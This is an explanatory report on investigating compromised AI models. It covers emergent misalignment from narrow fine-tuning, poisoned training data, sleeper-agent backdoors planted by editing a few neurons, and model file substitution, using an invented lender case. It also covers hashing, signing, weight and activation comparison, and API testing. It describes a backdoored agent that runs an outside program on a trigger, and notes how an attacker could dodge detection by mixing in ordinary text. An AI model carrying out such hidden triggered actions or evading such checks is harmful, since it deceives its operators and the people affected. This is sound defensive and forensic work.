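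Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and is still remarkable for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to GPT-4o after training on any one of several sets of wrong advice, on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on matching sets of correct advice did not have this effect. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with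 a list that began with robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and a reviewer is less likely to notice it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain the spread by "personas". In their account, the model has already learned a toxic character from human writing, and narrow bad training makes that character more active. They compared GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment, and the most important one corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening that feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions made such answers rarer.

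Later work supports part of this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

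A rival explanation, which remains unsettled, is that fine-tuning merely wears away earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues have a good argument against it, since a version of GPT-4o without that safety training became just as misaligned. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models with the best initial behaviour deteriorated most, as one would expect if safety training were wearing away. They concede, however, that those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

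It is also unclear which models are at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only two became reliably worse in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much it was affected. Their most affected model had 14 billion parameters, while one with 27 billion hardly changed.

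The two results can be reconciled. All eight models in the later study had 70 billion parameters or fewer, so it couldn't have detected a threshold at 200 billion. It also used many kinds of data, and Wang and colleagues had already found that training on bad advice affects a model's other behavior more than training on insecure code does. One model hardly changed, and Domingues and colleagues suspect that its unusual architecture kept LoRA from reaching much of the network. A company can't safely assume that a small model is immune.

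Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that the models learned most of the narrow task before misalignment appeared. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the skill after eight of 40 steps, with no measurable spread of misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that in most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore behave quite differently, and an investigator who has both can narrow down when the change happened.

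Zhang and colleagues also found that broad misalignment does not require bad intent. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most popular ones caused it to a lesser degree.

### Why the standard questions can miss it

Many researchers still test for emergent misalignment with the original eight questions. Domingues and colleagues compared those with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

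shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 50% of test answers before fine-tuning and in 65% afterwards, the shift is 0.15 divided by 0.5, or 0.3. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on one set of wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception. The eight-question test tracks overall misalignment fairly well but is poor at showing which behaviours have changed.

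This should worry a lender, because discrimination in lending is a legal matter. If someone had fine-tuned the hypothetical lender's model to remove its refusals, the lender would also have to check the model's credit decisions. None of these experiments measured credit decisions, and there could be no effect on them.

Misalignment can also stay hidden except in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as would happen in most real training. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer like code, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

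They got a similar result with recipes. A model trained on a set in which a fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues had in effect produced a backdoor without designing a trigger, because the model misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad part of its training data. An investigator who finds that a model misbehaves only when some feature is present therefore can't conclude that anyone chose that feature. Tests should include questions that resemble the suspect data, which is possible only if someone has kept the data.

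### Direct editing of weights

An attacker can also change the weights without any training, but this requires write access to where they are stored. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so models that a company builds itself are exposed as well as those it downloads.

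The clearest evidence from 2026 is Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration. A neural network contains many units, or neurons, that rarely become active. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to make a capable agent carry out a hidden command when a trigger appeared. Ten neurons account for less than 0.01% of the weights at the 8-billion-parameter model size that Microsoft tested. The edit needed no retraining, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for it.

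In one test that TechRadar describes, the altered agent was repairing server software and worked normally for three turns. When it met an ordinary "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, it told the computer to download and run an outside program. As with the broker's name in the lender case, the trigger arrived in the normal course of work, so nobody had to send the agent a secret phrase.

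Attackers may also need less skill than before. The researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, had asked Anthropic's model Claude to find out whether such a backdoor was possible, and Claude worked out much of the technique itself. But an attacker still needs access to the weights, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

An investigator can infer little about the effect of a change from its size. A check that ignores small differences between two weight files could therefore miss the edit it was meant to find. Because no training took place, the training data and logs will contain no trace of the edit, and the useful records are those showing who wrote to the storage system and when. A copy of the original weights is even more useful. Frontier AI agents can spot suspicious edits if asked to look, but Pogorelec quotes Papailiopoulos as writing that reliable detection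 requires a comparison with the unmodified original.

The pattern of weight differences can also help identify the method, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an implanted neuron tends to show up as a large change to a few groups of weights. In the invented lender case, the model refused 72 of the broker's applicants. An edit that forced an approval whenever the broker's name appeared would probably have approved all of them, so the refusals are weak evidence of a learned preference rather than a forced output.

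### Substitution of the model file

The simplest method is to replace the approved model with a different one rather than modify it. The attacker needs either write access to the location from which the servers load the model, or a way to replace the file at its source before the victim downloads it. The next time the system starts, it loads the new file, which then determines all of the model's behaviour.

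There is less experimental work on substitution itself, perhaps because a computer will run any compatible file it finds, which leaves little to discover. The contents of the substitute are of more interest, and an attacker could have produced them by any of the other methods. The incentive is clearest for shared models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that the high cost of training encourages people to reuse each other's models, so compromising one popular model can affect many users further down the line. An attacker may not need to alter the weights, because model packages often include program code, which The Hacker News (2026) lists as a separate target for tampering.

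Substitution should be the easiest of the four routes to prove. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if any part of those contents changes. If the owner recorded the approved model's hash, a different file will not match it. Storage logs may then show which account made the swap.

A fingerprint check can miss a replaced file in two cases. If the attacker replaced the file before the owner first downloaded it, the owner's fingerprint will match because the owner took it from the bad file. Only a fingerprint that the owner gets from the original developer through a separate route would reveal the switch. The attacker could also put back an old version with a known weakness. That file is genuine and its fingerprint is on the owner's list of approved models, so the owner needs a record of which version should be running on which date.

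The table compares the four routes. "Ordinary tests" here means measures of overall accuracy, routine business figures such as the approval rate, and standard safety questions.

| Route | Access needed | Visible in the data? | Visible in the weights file? | Visible in ordinary tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A way to add or alter training examples; no access to the model | Yes, if the owner kept the exact training set and someone recognises the false examples | Hardly, because the approved training run produced the file | Often, if the poison makes the model worse overall; seldom, if it plants a backdoor |
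| Unauthorised fine-tuning | The weights and a way to put a new version into service, or an account that allows fine-tuning | Only in the attacker's own dataset, if a copy survives | Yes, beside an earlier copy: broad changes, or an extra adapter file | Sometimes; misbehaviour limited to certain settings can escape |
| Direct editing of weights | Permission to write to the stored weights | No | Yes, beside the original: large changes to a few groups of weights | Rarely, unless a test happens to include the trigger |
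| Substitution of the file | Permission to write to the place the servers load from, or control of the source | No, because the owner's data played no part | Yes, if the owner has a trustworthy fingerprint and knows which version should be running | Depends on the substitute; a carefully altered copy can pass |

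## Preserving the evidence, and what must be recorded beforehand

On day 150 of the invented lender case, the evidence is scattered across a running server, a training folder, several sets of logs and a contractor's computers. Restarting the server will erase some of it, and routine clean-up software will delete more within weeks. If the team switches the model off, cleans the data and retrains before copying the evidence, it may fix the model and never find out who compromised it.

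### The first hours

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a workflow for investigating AI systems. For a model integrity compromise it comes down to five steps.

1. Establish what access the investigator has. A company that trained the model can examine its weights and data, while one that rents a model through an online service may have only its own logs.
2. Capture what vanishes first. This means anything held only in memory or passing over the network, such as the exact text the model is processing. Nobody should restart the server until someone has copied it.
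3. Freeze what changes. Retrieval stores, logs and settings are saved on disk but keep changing, so the team takes a dated snapshot of each and turns off automatic deletion.
4. Hash what is stable. The team copies the weights, checkpoints and training data, and computes a fingerprint of each copy so that it can show later that nobody altered it.
5. Ask the provider for the rest.

The team sends its request to the provider last because it first has to know what it is missing, but the request should still go out on the first day. A draft playbook from AI Investigations (2026) suggests naming the account and the time window and asking the provider to keep its records for longer than usual. Providers may delete their logs after 30 days or less, though the playbook gives this figure only as a guess.

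While copying the evidence, the hypothetical lender can keep the server running and send new applications to human staff, so that the compromised model no longer decides them. Even if the model had to keep deciding applications for another hour, the lender would expect less than one more excess loan. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry project, also recommends making forensic copies before containing the attack.

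According to *Evidence Preservation (Art. 73(6))*, the EU's AI Act requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Where that rule applies, a provider that immediately retrained its model and overwrote the old one could break the law.

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with white-box access has the weights and training data, one with grey-box access has only the logs and deployment records, and one with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. They consider grey-box access the most common in practice and the typical investigator to be a company that deploys someone else's model.

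In the imagined case of the financial advice firm, three parties investigate the same event and reach different conclusions. The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data, and links the bad advice to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm finds that the suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour alone and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly but not why, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

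In practice, access is often patchier than these levels suggest. The hypothetical lender has white-box access to its own fine-tuning because it holds the 40,000 loan files and the resulting weights. For the open-weight base model, it has the weights but not the training data.

### Hashes and the chain of custody

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and it can reveal that a model file has been substituted. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters and is designed to make it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash. Hashing a model with 8 billion weights takes about a minute, so there is little excuse for skipping it.

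The team stores the hash separately from the file. If a court or an insurer later doubts the copy, anyone can hash it again and compare the result with the stored hash. A match shows only that the copy has not changed since the first hash. If the hypothetical lender first hashes its training data on day 150, the data already contains the 200 false files.

A dataset of 40,000 loan files will usually produce a different hash if the files are exported in a different order, so the lender should hash the exact file that the training software read, not a fresh export from its database.

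The lender would record the hash in the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and how they protected its integrity. The record would also show where each item came from and who copied it, when, and with what tool. Analysts then work on a second copy and leave the first one alone.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) accepts that companies may not follow formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. It still recommends recording what the investigators did and protecting those records. A suspected inside job seems to justify formal custody procedures from the first hour. The hypothetical lender may later sue someone or claim on its insurance, and a custody record written months after the incident would be much less convincing.

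Even a perfectly preserved model may not reproduce its earlier outputs. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, and their answers can also depend on the settings, software version, retrieval store and any tools. If the hypothetical lender reran an application on day 150, its model might reject it despite having approved it on day 40. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers it essential to keep the model's raw outputs. Investigators should also save the settings and the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices.

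The evidence can be dangerous to handle. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, lists malicious programs hidden in model files as a sign of compromise. Analysts should therefore open their copies only on an isolated machine. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target AI tools used for forensic analysis. For example, a tool that summarises old prompts might follow instructions that an attacker planted in them.

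### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in an "order of volatility", starting with memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose adapting this order to AI systems, with nine layers from most to least volatile.

| | Layer | What it contains | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory | Calculations in progress on the specialised chips that run the model | Poor; usually requires monitoring tools installed beforehand |
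| 2 | Assembled context | The full text given to the model for one request, including the system prompt and retrieved passages | Good only if the system logs or intercepts it |
| 3 | Traffic in transit | Requests, answers and calls to tools as they cross the network | Good only if someone is already recording the traffic |
| 4 | Host memory | The state of the serving software in the server's ordinary memory | Possible in principle, but tools for interpreting it are immature |
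| 5 | Serving logs | Recorded requests, responses and routing decisions | Usually good, if logging was on |
| 6 | Retrieval store | The documents the system searches, and their index | Good, but a copy shows only one moment |
| 7 | Agent records | Saved actions, tool calls and memory | Good where the software keeps them |
| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | The trained model and earlier versions of it | Good for whoever holds them |
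| 9 | Training data, pipeline and lineage | The examples and the process that produced the model | Good for the developer; often out of reach for everyone else |

After a model integrity compromise, the upper layers mainly help rule out other explanations. If the assembled context for the broker's applications contains nothing unusual, the hypothetical lender can discount prompt injection and a corrupted retrieval store. The direct evidence of poisoning is in the training data and the weights.

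Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the resulting problem an inversion. The most durable evidence is often the best for explaining where a model's behaviour came from, but the developer or provider usually holds it, and the company harmed first is often a different one. That company may have plenty of logs of what the model did but nothing that explains why. The hypothetical lender is better placed than most because it did its own fine-tuning, although the contractor may have the only record of how the 200 false files were made.

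The ranking seems to overstate how long the durable layers last. Training software often deletes old checkpoints to save disk space, and a data team may overwrite last month's training set with this month's. An insider with the right permissions can delete either in seconds. The hypothetical lender should copy its training folder on the first day, and before doing anything else if an outside contractor still has access to it.

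Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their workflow on real investigations. They offer it as an initial framework rather than a validated standard, and concede that some steps, especially for investigators with black-box access, depend on methods that are still immature.

### Which record answers which question

Once the urgent copying is finished, the team has to decide what else to look for. The catalogue by Staeves and colleagues groups records into seven stages of an AI system's life, from governance and data collection to everyday use. They deliberately left the stages unordered, because the best evidence of a crime at one stage can be in the records of another. For example, a test report might show when poisoned data first affected a model.

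The table matches questions about a model integrity compromise to records from the catalogue. The catalogue does not list how long each record lasts, which depends mostly on the record owner's settings, so the last column gives only typical lifetimes.

| Question | Record that answers it | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples did the model learn from? | Dataset versions: raw, partly prepared and final | Owner; suppliers may have the raw data | Until someone overwrites or deletes them |
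| Who supplied the data, and when? | Transfer logs, contracts, invoices and payments | Owner, supplier, file-transfer service | Logs for weeks or months; accounts usually for years |
| How was the model trained? | Training configuration, code and performance figures | Owner, or the firm that ran the training | Indefinitely in version control; otherwise until a clean-up |
| When did its behaviour change during training? | Checkpoints and the base model | Owner; developer of the base model | Checkpoints often only until the run ends |
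| Who could have changed the weights? | Access logs for the weights store | Owner or cloud host | Often a few months |
| Which model was running on a given day? | Deployment records and packaged model files | Owner and host | As long as the deployment software keeps its history |
| What did the model decide, and from what input? | Prompts, outputs and serving logs | Owner or provider | From days to years, depending on settings |
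| When did the odd behaviour first appear? | Test results, monitoring, complaints and backups | Owner; complaints may be public | Backups for weeks or months; reports often for years |

Investigators cannot always interpret the records they have preserved. Staeves and colleagues judge that established forensic methods can show where data came from and whether someone replaced a model during deployment. Investigators would have to adapt existing methods to find alterations in a large training set, because there is too much data to read and automated anomaly detection is still too unreliable. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique for predicting how a given set of data will affect the resulting model.

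They therefore recommend starting with governance records, such as audit results, test reports and version histories, and often examining the model itself only as a last resort. This is good advice for the hypothetical lender, which could check its contracts and invoices to learn who had the opportunity to add loan files, without first examining the model's weights. It may work less well for an edit made directly to the weights, which could leave no sign in the records.

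Staeves and colleagues have tested the catalogue on one real case, the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. All 30 AI-related records mentioned in the case file fit into the catalogue. But most were policies and procedures, and none was training data, a checkpoint or a set of weights, so the test is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete for the records that matter most here.

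### What must exist beforehand

Every log has a retention period, even if nobody chose it. Suppose the hypothetical lender's system deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days. On day 150, the lender would have the full text of 24,000 decisions and would have lost it for the other 96,000. The surviving text would cover about 480 of the broker's 2,400 applications, which is probably enough to study the behaviour but not to show when it began.

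The retention period should cover the time a compromise could go unnoticed plus the time an investigation takes. Six months of logs would cover the lender's 150 days, but the earliest entries would start to expire about a month after that. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, a poisoned coding agent goes unnoticed for nine months, so the logs from the first three months would already be gone when it was discovered.

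Companies should keep training data and approved weights for at least as long as the model is in service, plus the time allowed for legal claims. This is cheap for a small company, since 40,000 loan files take up little space and a model with 8 billion weights typically occupies about 16 gigabytes. It is far more expensive for a developer that trains on much of the public web. The Coalition for Secure AI recognises that storage is limited and advises setting retention goals when designing the system. A developer that can't afford to keep every checkpoint can still keep the hashes and use them to identify a copy found elsewhere.

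Longer retention conflicts with privacy. A lender's prompts, for example, contain people's incomes and debts. Microsoft points out that strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and anonymised inputs, leave investigators with less evidence, and advises companies to resolve this conflict before an incident. One compromise is to encrypt the full prompts and have someone outside the team that runs the model keep the key and release it only for an investigation.

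The people best placed to poison a model may also be able to edit its records. OWASP calls for audit trails that nobody can alter, and NIST advises companies to send their logs continuously to a few log servers. If neither the data team nor the contractors can alter the logs on those servers, the copy of an entry will survive there even if someone deletes the original from the training system.

A company can also include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute all the later hashes, and the result will not match a recent hash that the company has given to an outside party.

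Neither method recovers what the system never recorded. An upload of 200 false loan files through an authorised account looks like ordinary work, and a log may show only that the account added a file. The cheapest precaution for the hypothetical lender would have been to record the supplier and delivery date of each loan file in a column of its training set. It could then have checked whether the files that favoured the broker came from one source.

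A company depends on its contract to obtain evidence held by a provider because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun note, providers have no standard way to disclose it. NIST recommends that contracts cover the disclosure of incidents and that companies include important suppliers in their incident planning. It also recommends planning for what happens after a contract ends, which matters because a company may discover a compromise only after it has changed providers.

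For AI, a useful contract would require the provider to:

- keep logs and old model versions when the customer asks, for a stated period;
- give notice before it changes or retires a model;
- identify the exact version in every response;
- hand over specified records within a fixed number of days.

The version identifier is especially important because a provider can update a model without changing its public name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated link between a model's behaviour and the exact version, settings and retrieved material that produced it. Without it, a customer may spend weeks testing a different model from the one that caused the harm. Providers may resist contract terms that require this, because storing old models costs money and the records may contain trade secrets or other customers' data. A small lender will have little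 power to insist on such terms, and one advantage of downloading an open-weight model and running it itself is that it doesn't need to.

### How current guidance and law compare

The NIST guide covers all kinds of computer systems. Its recommendations on evidence are sound, but they do not mention weights or training data, so a security team could follow them carefully and still copy only the server's disks and logs.

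The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is more specific, and includes copies of the weights and of the retrieval database among the evidence to preserve. Its suggested log fields include the time, the user's identity, the prompt, the output, the model version and any tools called. From those fields, an investigator could learn a good deal about what a model did but much less about how it was made. The framework's sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data includes scanning the dataset for anomalies and having a person review the scores, but has no step to preserve the dataset. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the coalition released the framework together with a paper on signing models.

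OWASP gives the fullest account of what to record in advance. It recommends documenting each model's checksums (hashes used to check whether a file has changed), origin, training settings and storage location, and the source of every dataset and who has had access to it. It also tells responders to secure the training data after a poisoning attack.

OWASP's chapter on supply-chain attacks lists removing the model's container (the package of software that runs it) as a containment step, but lists preserving the compromised files only after recovery. A team that followed the steps in order could destroy the evidence before reaching the instruction to save it.

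OWASP's example timetable for a critical incident increases this risk because it allows 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The hypothetical lender would struggle to find 200 false files among 40,000 in four hours, and a team working to that deadline would be tempted to wipe everything and start again.

According to the security firm Tangible Security, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Both requirements have been postponed, and for credit scoring they begin in December 2027.

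These duties would help an investigator who has only grey-box access, because they guarantee some record of what the system did. They would help much less in explaining a poisoned model. A complete set of Article 12 logs could contain all 120,000 of the hypothetical lender's decisions without any sign that someone had added 200 files to the training set months earlier. The Act separately requires technical documentation that describes the training data, but an honest employee could write an accurate description without noticing the false files, and the description wouldn't preserve them for an investigator to examine.

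### What the lender has and lacks on day 150

The lender in the invented case kept records about as well as a careful small company might, but nobody planned them for use in an investigation.

| Record | What the invented lender has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model now in service, plus the approved file and its hash from the day it went live | Nothing important |
| Base model | The copy it downloaded; the developer still publishes the original | The developer's training data |
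| Training set | The final file of 40,000 loan files | The supplier of each loan file, and a hash from the day of training |
| Training configuration | The settings and code | Nothing important |
| Checkpoints | None | All of them; the software deleted them after the run |
| Access log for the weights store | The last 90 days | The first 60 days in service, and the period before launch |
| Deployment records | The date the model went live and the account that released it | Nothing important |
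| Decisions | All 120,000 outcomes, with the broker's name where there was one | Nothing important |
| Prompts and raw outputs | The last 30 days | The first 120 days |

The lender can therefore check whether anyone has changed the weights since launch and search the training set for false files, but it can't yet connect those files to anyone. The missing supplier names hinder this investigation more than the missing prompts do, because the lender still has the outcome of every decision but no direct record of who provided which loan file.

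Other records may fill some of that gap. An old backup of the training folder may contain the suppliers' files as they were before the lender merged them, and the operating system may have recorded when each one arrived. Invoices may show how many files each supplier delivered. The file-transfer service may have its own log, which none of the suppliers can edit.

The contractor probably has the most revealing records and the strongest reason to destroy them. On day 150 the lender does not know this, since it has only a suspicious approval rate. It could send every data supplier the same request to preserve records, which would avoid accusing anyone but might warn the guilty one. Before sending it, the lender should copy everything it can get without the suppliers' help and ask a lawyer whether a court could order the rest preserved first.

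## Comparing the suspect model with an approved copy

On day 150, the invented lender still has the model file it approved at launch and can compare it with the one now making decisions. The approved file is its reference copy, a version known or believed to predate the compromise. Some comparisons take a minute, while others require running both models on thousands of texts. They can reveal only changes made after the reference copy was saved, so they can't expose the effect of the 200 false files, which were in the training set before the approved model existed.

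### Hashes and signatures

The lender hashes the file on its server and gets the same 64 characters it recorded at launch. If nobody has tampered with the recorded hash, this rules out a substituted file, a direct edit to the stored weights and any unauthorised fine-tuning that overwrote them. A LoRA adapter in a separate file would not change the hash, so the lender also has to check every other file in the model's folder and the settings that determine which files the server loads.

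A signed list of files makes the comparison easier. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in a model and covers the whole list with one digital signature. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the list and whether the files still match it. The checker should also reject any file that is not on the list, because an attacker could otherwise add an adapter without changing any listed hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that model repositories run these checks before anyone downloads a model.

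An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it, but can't forge the signature without the private key. Keys sometimes leak, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers certificates that expire soon after use. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. Owners who watch that log could notice signatures they never made.

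A signature can only reveal changes made to a model between signing and checking. CoSAI recommends signing the model at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. It also recommends checking the signature just before the server loads the file. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025.

None of this would have helped the hypothetical lender. Its model would have a valid signature correctly naming the lender as the signer, and would still favour the broker. A valid signature establishes the model's identity but is no evidence that the model has not been compromised.

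The lender can narrow down the source of the fault a little further by spending a few minutes comparing the hash of its downloaded base model with the hash of the version the developer still publishes. If they match, nobody altered the base model on the way to the lender. The fault must have come from the lender's training data, the developer's own training, or a change between the end of the lender's training and the approval of the file.

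Staeves and colleagues think established techniques can already answer only six of their 19 questions. One of the six is whether someone replaced the model during deployment. It is the only one about the identity of the model itself, as the others concern matters such as who was accountable and what users did. To answer it, investigators can examine the deployment software, the hosting agreement and the packaged copies of the model, preferably from both before and after the transfer to the server.

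### Compressed and converted files

Companies often quantize a model before using it, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This changes nearly every byte of the file, so an honestly quantized model will fail a hash check just as a tampered one does. Converting a model to another file format can also change its hash, even if no weight changes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem a "verifiability gap".

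CoSAI proposes that whoever converts a model check the old signature and then sign the new file. This creates a chain of signatures back to the original, but anyone relying on it has to trust that each company in the chain converted the model honestly.

An investigator who has the approved original can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings instead of relying on that trust. If the software always produces the same output from the same input, an unaltered file will match exactly. If its output varies, the investigator can check whether each stored weight is within the expected rounding error of the original. This test is weaker because an attacker might hide a change within the rounding error. If the conversion changes only the file format, it is enough to compare the weights instead of the bytes.

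### Differences between weights

When two hashes differ and no innocent reason explains it, an investigator can subtract one set of weights from the other. The result shows which parts of the model changed and by how much, and the pattern of changes can help distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from an implanted neuron.

LoRA leaves a distinctive change in a model's weights, even if someone has merged the adapter into them. Full fine-tuning can change each of the model's large grids of weights in thousands of independent ways, but LoRA restricts the change to combinations of a few patterns. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used eight patterns, in only one type of layer. An investigator who found that the two copies differed by so few patterns could be fairly confident that someone had used LoRA, although rounding blurs the patterns slightly.

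The size of the difference is much less informative. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters and measured how far its weights moved from the original. On a standard distance measure, one step of full fine-tuning moved them by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the distance alone how many training steps had been run.

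Investigators also can't tell from a difference in the weights whether anyone meant harm. The hypothetical lender's model differs from its base model because the lender fine-tuned it, and the difference combines the effects of 39,800 genuine files and 200 false ones. To separate those effects, the lender would need a second model trained only on the genuine files, and it can't train that model until it knows which files are false.

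Sometimes the investigator first has to find out which model to compare the suspect with. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, holds nearly three million repositories, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 60% of its models have no documented parent. For a model with seven billion weights, the *modelDNA* method reads 100 to 300 megabytes from fixed positions and compares these samples with those from possible parents. If the model was made by merging several others, the method can also estimate the proportion of each.

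Such a fingerprint is designed to survive fine-tuning, so it serves a different purpose from a hash. A model with seven billion weights normally takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the samples cover at most about 2% of it. They can identify the model's family but can't rule out a small edit elsewhere in the file.

### Reading a fine-tune from the model's activations

Subtracting the approved copy's weights from the suspect model's gives billions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A newer approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates while processing text.

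Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 texts, all unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens of every text, subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged the results. To interpret this average difference, they used one technique to translate it into related words. They also added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model was writing, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had taught.

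For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked that model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The researchers tested the method on 33 models with between one and 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They had trained 20 of these themselves, and other researchers had trained the rest. An AI agent received the results, asked the models up to five questions and tried to work out what each one had learned. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models and important details for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models identified at least the broad subject for 39% and important details for 1%, even with 50 questions.

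Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that these test models make the task unusually easy. Every example in a narrow training set shares a theme, so the model can learn to represent that theme regardless of the input. Ordinary training on varied conversations left little or no detectable trace. When the researchers added one unrelated text for every ten on the subject, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject.

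The method is still useful despite this limit, because an attacker in a hurry may well fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples. It also doesn't need an exact earlier copy. In tests on five sets of false facts in two model families, the agent did about as well when the reference was a much earlier version, from before the developer had trained the model to chat. An investigator who has lost the approved file could therefore use the public base model. But an attacker who knows about the technique can easily defeat it by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

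For the hypothetical lender, a comparison with the base model would probably show that the fine-tuning was about loans, which the lender already knows. The false files make up half a percent of the fine-tuning data, and the rest is also about loans. Nothing in the published results suggests that the method could pick out such a small part.

### Outputs on the same inputs

An investigator can also give both models the same inputs and look at where their answers differ. Differences in answers are easier to interpret than differences in activations, and if the model makes decisions, this comparison measures the harm directly.

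Suppose the contractor in the lender case had replaced the model file after launch instead of poisoning the data. The lender has the prompts from the last 30 days, about 480 of which name the broker. The running model would have approved about 466 of those, and the approved copy about 293. By rerunning the prompts on both, the lender would have found about 173 extra approvals, nearly all for that broker, and could have listed the affected applications.

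In the lender case as it stands, the suspect and approved files are identical. Any differences in their outputs would come from random choices or the serving software, and both models would favour the broker equally.

### Testing a model through an API

A company that rents a model through an API (an online connection for sending requests and receiving answers) has no model file to hash, but it can still test whether two sets of answers are likely to have come from the same model. It can compare the rented model's current answers with those from a public copy running on its own computer, or with answers it saved earlier from the same endpoint (the address at which the provider serves the model).

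Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the best-known test of this kind. It collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources, and counts how many positions in two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. It then calculates

distance = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

If answers match in 20 positions within each source but in only 15 between the sources, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15), or 10. If the sources are the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The test estimates the distances that chance alone would produce, and raises an alarm only if the measured distance is larger than 95% of them.

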